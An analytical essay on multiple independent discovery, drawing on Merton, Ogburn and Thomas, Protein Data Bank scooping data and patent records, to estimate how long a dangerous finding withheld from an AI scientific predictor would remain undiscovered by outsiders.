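# Multiple independent discovery and the expected shelf life of withheld AI findings

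## Discoveries made more than once, and why that matters for secrecy

Multiple independent discovery occurs when two or more people or teams find the same result without learning it from one another. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both worked out the calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Historians and sociologists have collected such cases for more than a century, mostly to learn how far science depends on exceptional individuals. The cases also bear on how long it will take someone else to make a discovery that has been kept secret.

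Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system a question in biology or chemistry and gets a correct answer that would help someone do great harm. The laboratory can choose not to publish the answer, but it cannot stop other people from working on the same problem, and once one of them succeeds, withholding the answer no longer protects anyone. Withholding only gains time, and the laboratory has to estimate how much when it decides whether to publish.

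In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by weighing those theories against each other, and gives its answers as probabilities. Bengio and colleagues offered this design as a safer alternative to AI agents because it would have no goals of its own and would take no steps to bring anything about. But a system without goals can still return a true answer that is dangerous to know, and people then have to decide what to do with it.

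A *scientific predictor* is an AI system that answers scientific questions and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. A *withheld finding* is a result that its holder does not publish because someone could use it to do harm, and the *custodian* is the person or body that decides whether to publish it. Outsiders can obtain a withheld finding through *rediscovery*, when someone reaches the same result without having learned it from the first finder, or through a *leak*, when the finding reaches them by disclosure, theft or inference from clues. Its *shelf life* is the time from the decision to withhold it until an outsider obtains it by either route. The *rediscovery rate* is the chance per unit of time, such as a year, that someone will rediscover a result that nobody has yet rediscovered.

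The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more people or teams a *multiple* and a discovery made only once a *singleton*. In computer security, a *collision* occurs when two parties independently find the same software flaw, and an *embargo* is an agreed period during which people keep a reported flaw private so that someone can fix it. When the likely rediscoverer is another AI system, much depends on the *capability lag*, the time until a rival or openly available model can do what the leading model does now.

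### The list of 148

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) compiled the best-known collection of multiples. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. They worked mainly from histories of science, and most of their cases date from the last few centuries. For example, four astronomers independently observed sunspots in 1611. Five people had a claim to discovering ether's use as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846, and nine had a claim to inventing the telescope.

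Ogburn and Thomas used the list to argue that most of an invention is old. The steamboat needs a boat and a steam engine, and once a society has both, along with enough capable people, someone will very likely combine them. Ogburn thought that the distribution of inborn ability stays much the same over long periods, so there are always capable people. On this view, the timing of inventions depends on changes in the stock of knowledge and tools, and no single inventor is indispensable.

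The conclusion depends, though, on a condition that is hard to check. Ogburn and Thomas held that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, but also that nobody can know this in advance. Ogburn's reason was that nobody can list all the preconditions. The aeroplane had to wait for a light and powerful engine, but that alone does not explain why it came when it did and not ten years earlier. The wheel seems to have had a single origin, although rolling logs and domesticated animals almost certainly existed in more than one place. Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists are meant to show that once an idea is "close" to existing knowledge, several people are likely to have it at about the same time. A custodian would then need to know how close the withheld finding is, and a list of past coincidences is little help with that.

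### Merton's hypothesis

Four decades later, Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) examined discoveries with only one known author. Ogburn had set these aside, reasoning that once an invention is widely known, nobody needs to invent it again. Merton hypothesized that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation.

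Merton's starting point was close to that of Ogburn and Thomas. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because their own science has led them there. If several people then reach the same result without any contact with each other, one person's unusual talent cannot explain it.

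The remaining discoveries are singletons, which have only one name attached. Merton claimed that a great many of these would have been multiples if the first publication had not forestalled other researchers. For example, a chemist who is six months from the same result reads the first paper and drops the project, so a historian later finds only one discoverer.

Merton had two kinds of evidence that multiple discovery is the rule in science. One was that scientists behave as if rivals were close behind them. He describes researchers who become secretive early in an inquiry and then rush into print to establish a claim. In one sample of eminent American scientists, rivalry came second only to curiosity as a motive for work. The United States even had an information exchange for the life sciences, intended partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning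 that someone else had done the work. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for Merton's view. But the evidence is indirect, because scientists who believe they have rivals may overestimate how close those rivals are.

The other sort of evidence is much closer to the custodian's situation. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English physicist and chemist, left much of his work unpublished, so it could not forestall other researchers. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts from Merton that others made the same discoveries again. The intervals varied a good deal, even within his work on electricity. Cavendish had the inverse-square law of electric force by about 1773, about twelve years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. He had an early form of Ohm's law in 1781, forty-six years before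 Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

Merton's account of multiple discovery leaves room for genius. He describes a scientist of genius as the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists of varying talent. Had the genius's work stayed unknown, many other scientists would together still have made the discoveries. The same might be true of a scientific predictor's finding that is well ahead of its field. Several groups would each have to find a part of it, possibly at different times.

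Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples closely. Merton reported that 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, six had five, eight had six, one had seven and two had nine. The discoveries were made within a year of each other in a fifth of the cases, and ten or more years apart in 34 per cent.

Merton also used the same collection to gauge roughly how scientists felt about being duplicated. Of the 36 multiples from before 1700, 92 per cent led to a fight over priority. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century and to 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton tentatively suggested that scientists had come to expect others to make the same discoveries because every field had so many more investigators.

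If Merton is right about forestalling, other teams stop working on a problem when someone publishes the answer. A custodian who withholds a finding leaves them all at work, including the chemist who was six months away, and so makes it more likely that a would-be singleton becomes a multiple.

### What the lists leave out

The collections of 148 and 264 multiple discoveries cannot be used to estimate what share of all discoveries were multiples, because nobody listed the discoveries that one person made alone in the same centuries. Nor did anyone count the capable people who worked on each problem without solving it.

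Merton conceded that for any multiple discovery, "we usually do not know how many others were at work" on the problem without solving it, and that discovery is inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". The missing quantity, he wrote, was how many scientists, and how competent, must concentrate on a given kind of problem to make a solution highly probable within a given time. The custodian of a withheld finding faces nearly the same question, which nobody could answer in 1963.

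Merton applied the point to research funding. He warned that if a funding body supports only one group per problem to avoid duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". By the same reasoning, a withheld finding may stay secret when very few outsiders work on the problem, even if the theory of multiples is entirely correct.

Merton answered the complaint about uncounted singletons by arguing that most of them were forestalled multiples, meaning that others would have made the same discovery if the first had not been announced. This answer protects his hypothesis from nearly any evidence, because a discovery made twice supports it and a discovery made once can always be counted as forestalled. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton's own description of it as an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".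 It can still be tested to some extent against unpublished papers, like those of Cavendish, and abandoned drafts. Later researchers looked for proper denominators in papers and patents, and they still disagree over whether a simple Poisson model of chance fits the counts.

Some discoveries also look like real singletons. Whitty suggests that results which depend on "big machinery", a large body of difficult technique, are unlikely to be found twice independently, because the few people who command the technique know each other and coordinate their work. His example is a conjecture about the colouring of graphs, which two sets of mathematicians proposed independently in about 1977 but which was proved only once, in 1998. The proof came in the doctoral thesis of Tom Fowler, a student of one of the leading exponents of the technique, and Whitty judges that the chance of a simultaneous proof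 that year was very remote. For a custodian, the number of people equipped to solve a problem matters more than the much larger number who are interested in it.

Some entries in the collections may not be independent. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the thought that led him to prove the chemical transmission of nerve impulses. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had published the basic idea eighteen years before that night. People can also forget where they read someone else's idea. Where that happened, the historical multiple was in effect an unnoticed leak, and the collections overstate how often people find things from scratch. A finding that never left the custodian's hands can't be rediscovered this way, although a rumour that it exists might have some of the same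 effect.

### What counts as the same discovery

A deeper objection is that historians sometimes make different discoveries look the same. Ogburn and Thomas credited the conservation of energy to five men in the 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn looked at what the supposed co-discoverers had done and concluded, in a passage that Whitty quotes, that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Kuhn saw separate experimental and conceptual pieces appear in quick and disorderly succession, and the theory took shape from them soon afterwards.

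The sociologist Augustine Brannigan made a related argument about Gregor Mendel, another entry on the 1922 list. In the usual story, Mendel found the laws of heredity in 1865 and was ignored, and three botanists found them again in 1900. Brannigan replied that Mendel had been writing about plant hybrids, a concern of his own day, and that the botanists of 1900 turned his paper into the founding document of genetics during a priority dispute. On this view, "discovery" is a status that a community gives to work later, and lists of multiples record those judgments.

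The economist Don Patinkin wanted a stricter test. He credited people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a passing remark or something a later reader could extract from it. By that standard, he denied that Michał Kalecki or the Stockholm economists of the 1930s had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment.

Ogburn and Thomas were not always sure whether two contributions counted as the same discovery. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and William Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different, and they admitted to doubts about other cases. The answer depends largely on how abstractly the discovery is described. *Progression of the Inevitable* argues that the electric incandescent bulb was bound to appear, but that Edison's particular version, with its coil of carbonised bamboo in a vacuum, was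 not. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel list 23 people who invented an incandescent bulb before Edison.

This dispute matters less to a custodian than to a historian, because the custodian can define a discovery by the harm it makes possible. An outsider who can cause the same harm by a different method has the capability the custodian was trying to withhold, even if a historian would call it a separate discovery. The relevant discovery is therefore any method of causing that harm, and this broad definition increases the number of possible rediscoverers and shortens the expected shelf life. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), a recent attempt to count multiples, also groups discoveries by function. It treats papers as the same discovery when they independently displace the same earlier work in later citations.

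Kuhn's point, however, is that someone who holds one piece of a theory does not yet hold the theory. A historian who lists that person as a co-discoverer makes rediscovery look easier than it was. But if separate groups publish most of what a dangerous result requires, the remaining protection depends on how hard the last missing piece is to find.

Kuhn's kind of analysis cannot explain away every multiple as relabelling. Mathematical results are often exact enough to show whether two people found the same thing. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions, appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty cites historians who examined possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures and concluded that the discoveries were independent. They also thought that nothing in the general trend of mathematics made such a specific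 discovery inevitable.

### Inevitable does not mean soon

Merton wrote that the discoveries of a genius, had they stayed unknown, "would eventually be rediscovered". Anyone withholding a finding has to estimate how long rediscovery will take, and the historical intervals range from hours to centuries. For example, Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619. The next version Whitty found was in a French publication of 1887, followed by two more in 1905 and 1907.

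Urgent need does not reliably bring a discovery sooner. Merton's favourite example of a practical problem that drew scientists in was finding longitude at sea, which helped steer Newton towards his theory of the Moon's motion. Seafaring nations badly wanted a solution, and some of the best minds in Europe were working on it. But *Classics in Historiography of Science* points out that the theory could not have come before the mechanics of Newton's *Principia*, and that the accuracy of astronomical measurement limited what he could do with it.

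Often a problem stays unsolved until a particular step makes the solution possible, and then several people find it at almost the same time. Whitty calls such a step an "unlocking idea" and gives several examples. Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem in 1859, and two mathematicians independently completed it in 1896. Two mathematicians proved a 1926 conjecture about matrices at about the same time, around 1980, some twenty years after a weaker result had pointed the way. Work on small gaps between primes was stuck for almost two decades until a breakthrough in 2005, and two independent advances followed in 2013.

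In such histories, the yearly chance of rediscovery is close to zero for a long time and then jumps, so a constant rate describes them badly. A custodian therefore needs to ask which of the scientific predictor's steps outsiders have not yet taken, and whether any of those steps is about to be published. Low activity in a field today is weak evidence of how active the field will be after the unlocking idea appears.

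Published results can also be overlooked until someone has a use for them. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, but most of it was already in an 1870 treatise by Camille Jordan. One explanation Whitty reports is that the theorem was of little use until mathematicians had a classification of the finite simple groups to combine it with. Carbon nanotubes have a similar history. According to the encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery*, groups at IBM and NEC generally get the credit for discovering them in the 1990s, despite evidence that Russian researchers had reported them in the 1950s. A custodian can take little comfort from this kind of neglect, since people who want to do harm already have a use for a dangerous finding.

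In Merton and Barber's data, a fifth of the rediscoveries came within a year and a third took at least a decade, but these shares are not the odds for a withheld finding. They cover only discoveries that somebody made again, so they leave out results that nobody repeated. They also come mostly from published work. Once a discovery is well known, nobody can make it independently, so publication keeps many long intervals out of the record. The long intervals that remain tend to come from papers that hardly anyone read, such as Mendel's, and those cases are the most like a secret. Both distortions make the recorded intervals shorter than the wait for a typical withheld finding would be, at least if the people looking for it were as few and as slow as in the past.

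So anyone withholding a result has good reason to expect its rediscovery, especially if it lies close to published work and many outsiders have the means to reach it. Whether a delay is worthwhile when rediscovery is nearly certain is a separate question. Neither Merton nor Ogburn and Thomas offered a way to predict whether rediscovery will take months or decades, and Cavendish's unpublished results included examples of both.

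## Starting rates from papers and patents

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected examples of multiple discovery without counting all discoveries, so their lists don't give a rate. Measuring a rate means starting from a whole population, such as every protein structure in an archive or every patent from a given period, and counting how many of its members had a twin, meaning the same work done independently by someone else. Clancy has gathered attempts to do this, and their estimates range from about one patent in five thousand to about one new technical term in eighteen. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each researcher counted as a twin and how much time they allowed for one to appear.

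A custodian needs to know the chance per year that someone else will rediscover a withheld finding, which none of these researchers set out to measure. They measured how often two teams overlapped during a window that could be a few months or a whole career, so the length of the window matters as much as the percentage.

### Losing the race to publish

The oldest count comes from a survey in the spring of 1966, when the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever "anticipated" their work, or scooped them. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said it had happened at least once, and 16 per cent said more than once. Hagstrom also asked how worried they were about being scooped on their current research, and 1.2 per cent said this had already happened.

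The 1.2 per cent figure is more useful because it concerns a single project. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average and that the risk stays even over a project's life, so he doubles the figure to about 2.5 per cent per project. That is probably a little low, because a scientist who had already dropped a project after losing the race would not have called it current research. The career figure also suggests that the estimate is low. At 2.5 per cent per project, it takes about 39 projects to reach a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss, which is a lot for a sample that presumably included young academics. But people looking back over a career may use the word "anticipated" more loosely.

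Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used records from the Protein Data Bank instead of memories. The bank is an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require structural biologists to deposit a structure there before publication, and the archive keeps the deposit secret until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. If a second team deposits the same protein while the first team's deposit is still secret, the second team cannot have copied that deposit. Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if they fell in the same group at 50 per cent sequence similarity.

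There were 1,611 such races among 67,297 structures from 1999 to 2017, involving just under 5 per cent of the structures. The chance that a rival would scoop a team between deposit and release was 2.9 per cent. The count excludes near-ties and pairs of papers that a journal published as companions, so the real overlap was somewhat larger.

Clancy compares the 2.9 per cent with Hagstrom's 2.5 and treats both as roughly the risk to one research project, but the two figures cover very different periods. Hill and Stein measure from when a team finishes its structure to its release, usually two to six months later. If the rate holds, a 2.9 per cent chance over four months is about 8.5 per cent a year. The annual rate would be about 6 per cent if the period were six months and 16 per cent if it were two. The annual rate is the better reading for a custodian, who also starts with a finished result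 that nobody else has published.

The archive also shows how many other teams were working on the same structure. Most depositors record when they collected their X-ray data, which is typically one to two years before deposit. Hill and Stein used those dates to identify 1,778 cases in which a rival's structure came out after a team had collected its data but before it had deposited a structure. In another 979 cases in the same sample, the losing team had already deposited. If the winners had withheld their structures, most of the 1,778 teams would presumably have finished the same ones.

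If that ratio holds across the archive, rivals scooped about 8 per cent of teams between data collection and release, or 4 per cent a year over roughly two years. This figure excludes teams that gave up after seeing the rival's paper, because they never deposited anything. Structural biology therefore suggests a rate of between 4 and 9 per cent a year, well above the 2 to 3 per cent that Clancy uses.

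Protein structures are an unusually clean case for studying independent discovery, because each has one right answer and structural biologists solve 91 per cent of them by the same technique, X-ray crystallography. By contrast, two economists studying how a minimum wage affects employment can write papers so different that neither scoops the other. A withheld finding that answers a precise question by known methods is more like a protein structure than a minimum wage study.

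Specialists' estimates are a poor substitute for these counts. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that someone would scoop a promising finished project before it was published. The average answer was 27 per cent. The actual rate in the archive was 2.9 per cent overall, and 8.1 per cent in a subset chosen to resemble the question, in which one of the competing teams had published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Hill and Stein allow that the respondents may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind. Still, Merton took scientists' fear of rivals as evidence, and here their estimates were at least three times the measured rate. A custodian who asks experts how soon others will make the same finding should probably expect answers that are too short.

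### Shared words and shared credit

Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for simultaneous discoveries by tracking new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. According to Clancy, they compiled the terms that had appeared in the field's articles between 1991 and 2006, then looked for new ones from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 new terms that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) had entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Most of these terms came from other disciplines, so when two papers introduced the same term, it usually meant that two authors had separately noticed that an outside idea would be useful. Clancy thinks 5.6 per cent is too high, since one author can publish two papers with the same new term in a year, and suggests 2 to 3 per cent instead, though this is a guess rather than a calculation from the data.

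Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used citations to find papers that report the same discovery. If later authors keep citing the same two papers side by side in one bracket, they probably regard the two as the same discovery. An automated search of the medical database PubMed found 10,927 such pairs. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* lists Bikard's four measures of how alike two papers are: how often others cite them together, how similar their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

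Bikard's pairs are useful for studying twins but a poor basis for estimating how often they occur. Dividing the pairs by PubMed's 29.3 million papers gives less than 0.04 per cent, but most of those papers could not have been in a pair. Each paper needed at least five citations, and the search required the full text of at least three later papers that cited both. Nobody seems to know how many papers qualify. The rate would be 3 per cent if one in 80 did, and well under a tenth of one per cent if half did. Hill and Stein add that a method based on shared citations misses any rival whose paper was unpublished or rarely cited.

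### What patent offices record

Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by the about 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent. That rate counts every decision as a true duplicate, even though the office ruled that there was no interference in 3.5 per cent of them.

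The 0.02 per cent rate is so far below the others that it probably measures something else. An interference happens only if two inventors both apply for a patent and both think the claim is worth fighting over. An inventor who searches the records, finds the earlier patent and stops is not counted. The rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often legal contests happen, but a custodian can learn very little from it about how often people have the same idea.

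Rejections for lack of novelty are a broader measure. Clancy starts with a sample of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, which Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) had studied. Examiners cited slightly more than 200,000 of them, or 14 per cent, as grounds for rejecting an application filed in the following decade. Many such rejections are minor, and the applicant responds by narrowing a claim that was too broad.

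To exclude these, Clancy used Frakes and Wasserman (2014), who followed another 1.4 million applications. Examiners objected to the novelty of 56 per cent of them at some point, and 32 per cent never became patents. At most 57 per cent of novelty objections were therefore fatal, and that assumes every failure was due to lack of novelty, which is certainly untrue. Taking 57 per cent of 14 per cent gives 8 per cent a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

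Clancy has little confidence in the 8 per cent figure, which could be too high or too low. It counts some rejected applicants who had seen the earlier patent and were trying to get round it, and it misses people who would have reinvented the same thing but checked the records first and gave up. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that applications overlapping with a pending one fell by only 5 to 15 per cent when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting for the patent to issue. Most overlap therefore did not come from inventors who had no way of knowing about the earlier application.

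Some coincident discoveries are not independent. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied the engineers who write the technical standards for mobile phones. Attendance lists for 77 meetings of one working group between 1999 and 2010 show 939 participants from 53 firms. Inventors whose firms had received the same documents were more likely to produce similar patents afterwards. Meeting in person had a larger effect, raising the likelihood by a factor of up to about five. Conversation of this kind raises the raw counts, so they overstate how often outsiders would reach a finding they had heard nothing about. A custodian can keep an answer out of such meetings but usually can't keep out the question, and a shared list of problems was part of why the engineers' inventions converged.

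### Twenty years at a constant rate

Clancy uses a thought experiment to estimate the chance of eventual rediscovery from the chance of simultaneous discovery. Suppose a project takes a year from conception to publication, and the chance of being scooped in that year is 2 to 3 per cent. Suppose also that the researcher drops the idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it stays the same in every later year. If *p* is the yearly chance, the probability that nobody has published after *t* years is (1 − *p*) to the power *t*.

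At a 2 per cent chance of discovery a year, 67 per cent of ideas are still undiscovered after twenty years, and at 3 per cent, 54 per cent are. An ordinary paper struck from the record would therefore more likely than not stay unwritten for two decades. If the project had taken two years, the 2 to 3 per cent chance would cover two years instead of one, and 74 to 82 per cent of ideas would remain undiscovered after twenty. At a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, 98 per cent would remain undiscovered over the same period.

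At 10 per cent a year, only 12 per cent of discoveries would still have no second discoverer after twenty years. Clancy uses that rate to illustrate what might happen to important ideas, and did not measure it. The Protein Data Bank rates of 4 to 9 per cent would leave between 44 and 15 per cent. So the claim that most discoveries have no backup discoverer depends a good deal on whether the 2.9 per cent covers a project, a year or a few months.

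The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate can rise suddenly when a new idea makes a discovery possible, or fall when a field loses interest. This assumption is even weaker when it is used to convert 2.9 per cent in a few months to 8.5 per cent a year. Two teams often start on a protein at the same time because a new method or result has just made it feasible, so a second team may be most likely to succeed in the months around the first success.

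The other large assumption is that all ideas are equally likely to be found. If a few ideas have many people working on them and most have almost none, an average rate describes neither group. The popular ideas are found early, and those still unfound after ten years are mainly ones that few people were looking for.

### Importance, before and after

Structural biology gives the best evidence on how much competition varies between ideas. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using only facts available before a scientist started on it, such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They used this prediction to measure how important the protein would have looked at the time. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to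 be in a race than proteins at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster.

An increase of 60 per cent is smaller than one might expect if everyone chased the big prizes. At the extreme, though, Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Most of the crowding seems to happen around a few targets, and moving from a dull problem to a fairly interesting one changes the odds much less.

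Other evidence also links more valuable work to more competition. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after allowing for how many papers they had written. Patents that owners kept renewing or fought over in court were more likely to block a later application. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied how promising a project sounded, and researchers in several fields expected more competition for the promising ones.

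Studies of major inventions report far higher shares of multiple discovery than any of the counts of papers. The legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), concludes from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia list of historic inventions and searched for rivals to each. For 105 of them (55 per cent), someone else had at least described a workable mechanism or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 per cent), someone else had succeeded or come close.

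Potter's looser categories include some only distantly related inventions. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs made one, and almost certainly could not have built it with the materials of the day. Potter counts it because the question was whether anyone else would have come up with the invention. For a custodian, the 38 per cent is the safer figure, since a description that nobody can carry out does no harm yet. Even that figure depends on many judgements about who knew of whose work. For instance, Thomas Hancock began vulcanizing rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and Potter tried to exclude cases like that.

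Potter's figure of 38 per cent has no unit of time, so converting it to an annual rate requires assuming how long a second inventor typically had to succeed before news of the first stopped further attempts. Five years gives about 9 per cent a year, ten years nearer 5 per cent, and two years about 21 per cent. These windows are only illustrations, but the resulting rates for major inventions are at or above those of the protein races and several times that of the average paper.

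Clancy argues that the gap exists because people can often see in advance that a result will matter. Discoveries are fragile when their importance shows only afterwards, because few people are looking for them and a long time may pass before anyone tries again. Potter doubts that this is much of a danger, because the list of historic inventions has a high share of multiples even though it includes some that people valued only later, such as electrical induction. But Potter did not separate the two kinds, and admits that the evidence is weak without doing so. A list made up mostly of inventions with obvious value, such as safety lamps and telegraphs, would show a high share of multiples even if every invention valued only later were a singleton. Lemley's observation that true singletons often come from accidents or experimental errors favours Clancy's explanation, since nobody was aiming at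 those results.

The starting rate for a withheld finding should depend on how important the result looked to outsiders before anyone had it. The custodian already knows the answer and may find it hard to remember how unpromising the question once seemed. If the finding overcomes an obstacle that specialists have long wanted to overcome, the higher rates apply. Somebody thought to put the question to a scientific predictor, which is some evidence that others will think of it too. If the danger turned up as a by-product of a harmless question, outsiders have no particular result to look for, and the rate for an average paper is a better starting point, though even that may be too high.

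Citations measure credit, and a result that nobody could decently publish earns none, so fewer academics will pursue it than its importance would suggest. But researchers looking only for a useful result may also find a harmful one close to it, so the custodian should count every team whose work would expose the finding, whatever its aim. Most results that a custodian immediately recognises as dangerous will be dangerous in some way that experts already worry about, which puts them nearer the visible end of the scale than the hidden one.

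### Apples, hands and the long tail

The pattern of twos, threes and fours in the historians' lists may still carry some information about chance. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many chances to happen but is unlikely each time. If the average is *m* hands per apple, the probability that an apple gets exactly *k* hands is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!.

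When *m* is 1, as it is with equal numbers of hands and apples, the probability is 37 per cent for no hands, 37 per cent for one and 26 per cent for more than one. If science follows this model, people never make 37 per cent of the discoveries open to them, and 42 per cent of the discoveries they do make are multiples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea in the late 1970s. If many researchers each have a small chance of success, a good number of multiples will appear by chance, so their existence does not prove that any particular discovery was inevitable.

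The average of 1 was chosen for convenience, because nobody has counted the possible discoveries. It also fits poorly with the counts of papers. For only 3 per cent of completed discoveries to be multiples, the average, *m*, would have to be about 0.06, and 94 per cent of possible discoveries would then go unmade. Part of the gap may be due to forestalling. Brannigan and Wanner (1983) objected that, because of forestalling, each success lowers the chance of another, so discoveries are not independent draws.

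Merton's 264 multiples offer a simple test of the Poisson model. With *m* at 1, the model predicts 184 pairs, 61 triples, 15 fourfold and 3 fivefold discoveries, and less than one case with six or more discoverers. Merton's counts were 179, 51, 17, 6 and 11. The model fits the small groups fairly well but predicts far too few large ones. Forestalling, in which a successful discoverer puts others off, cannot explain the excess because it would make large groups rarer than the model predicts. Very uneven rates would explain it, with a few easy and obvious discoveries attracting many people. Historians may also have searched harder for extra claimants to famous inventions.

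Li, Lin and Wu, in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), found this excess in four datasets. These were Merton's cases, Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, and a new set drawn from 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020. All four had a long tail that fits a power law but not a Poisson curve. The protein data matter most here because the archive's records don't depend on anyone searching harder for rival work on famous molecules.

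Li, Lin and Wu still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, as Merton believed, but a long tail is weak support for that. For any given average, the more discoverers concentrate on some discoveries, the more of the others go unmade. If the rates of different discoveries averaged 1 but followed an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones, half of all possible discoveries would go unmade, compared with 37 per cent if every rate were 1. For a custodian, the long tail makes the average a poor guide to any one finding and makes evidence about who is working on the problem very useful.

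Li, Lin and Wu's new set of multiples groups papers that displaced the same earlier work. They use the disruption index to decide which papers did. For a given paper, the index counts the later papers that cite only it, those that cite both it and its references, and those that cite only its references. The score is the first count minus the second, divided by the total of all three. A high score means that later authors cite the new paper and have stopped citing what it built on. Li, Lin and Wu argue that the paper has then displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles.

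Grouping papers this way can identify work that later scientists used for the same purpose. High-scoring papers were in the same field as the reference they displaced 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random pairs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing used different mathematics to find the same limit on computation, and their papers are grouped together because both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper.

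But two papers can displace the same reference while answering different questions about it, and a shared field label does not show that their contents match. The index also does not show whether one author learned from the other. Li, Lin and Wu give the double helix as an example, pairing the paper by James Watson and Francis Crick with the one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen unpublished data from Franklin's laboratory, so a custodian would count that case as at least partly a leak.

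The index can also miss real twins. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out that one citation between twin papers can greatly lower the score, because later papers that cite both are then treated as citing a paper and its reference. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal, and each cited the other. Those citations lowered their papers' scores from 0.80 and 0.085 to −0.64 and −0.11, respectively. Li, Lin and Wu kept only papers above 0.2, so a pair like this would drop out.

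Kim and colleagues built an alternative that uses the whole citation network to find papers from the same year that later work used in the most similar way. They found 18,417 candidate pairs in physics journals and checked the 80 most-cited papers by hand. Fewer than half of these papers (34) had an independent twin that their authors acknowledged, which is what a custodian would call rediscovery. In another 30 cases, the same authors had split one discovery between two papers.

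### Choosing a first figure

A custodian can choose a starting rate by the kind of finding, then adjust it. The rates below describe human researchers working before about 2020, and competition from AI models would raise them. Each rate applies to one route to one result. If three unrelated methods would allow the same harm and each has a 3 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the starting rate is about 9 per cent. The top row uses the patent rejections, because the number of interferences reflects how often people litigate more than how often they have the same idea. The second row uses Clancy's range, the third uses the two readings of the Protein Data Bank, and the last is a judgement based on the major inventions and the protein races that reached the leading journals. The number of teams working on the problem, if known, is a better guide than the table.

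| Type of finding | Starting rate per year | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of a design or process, of interest to few people | about 1% | 95% | 82% |
| Average research result, or one whose importance shows only afterwards | 2–3% | 86–90% | 54–67% |
| Answer to a well-defined question that standard methods can settle | 4–9% | 62–82% | 15–44% |
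| Result that specialists already want and several teams are pursuing | 10–15% | 44–59% | 4–12% |

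## How long secret discoveries have lasted

The rates from papers and patents come from work that people meant to publish. A custodian can check them against discoveries that one group deliberately kept secret and another made independently. Few such cases are usable, because historians need dates for both discoveries and have them mainly in nuclear physics and cryptography, where governments kept good files and eventually opened some of them. In those cases, the gap between the two discoveries ranges from zero to sixteen years.

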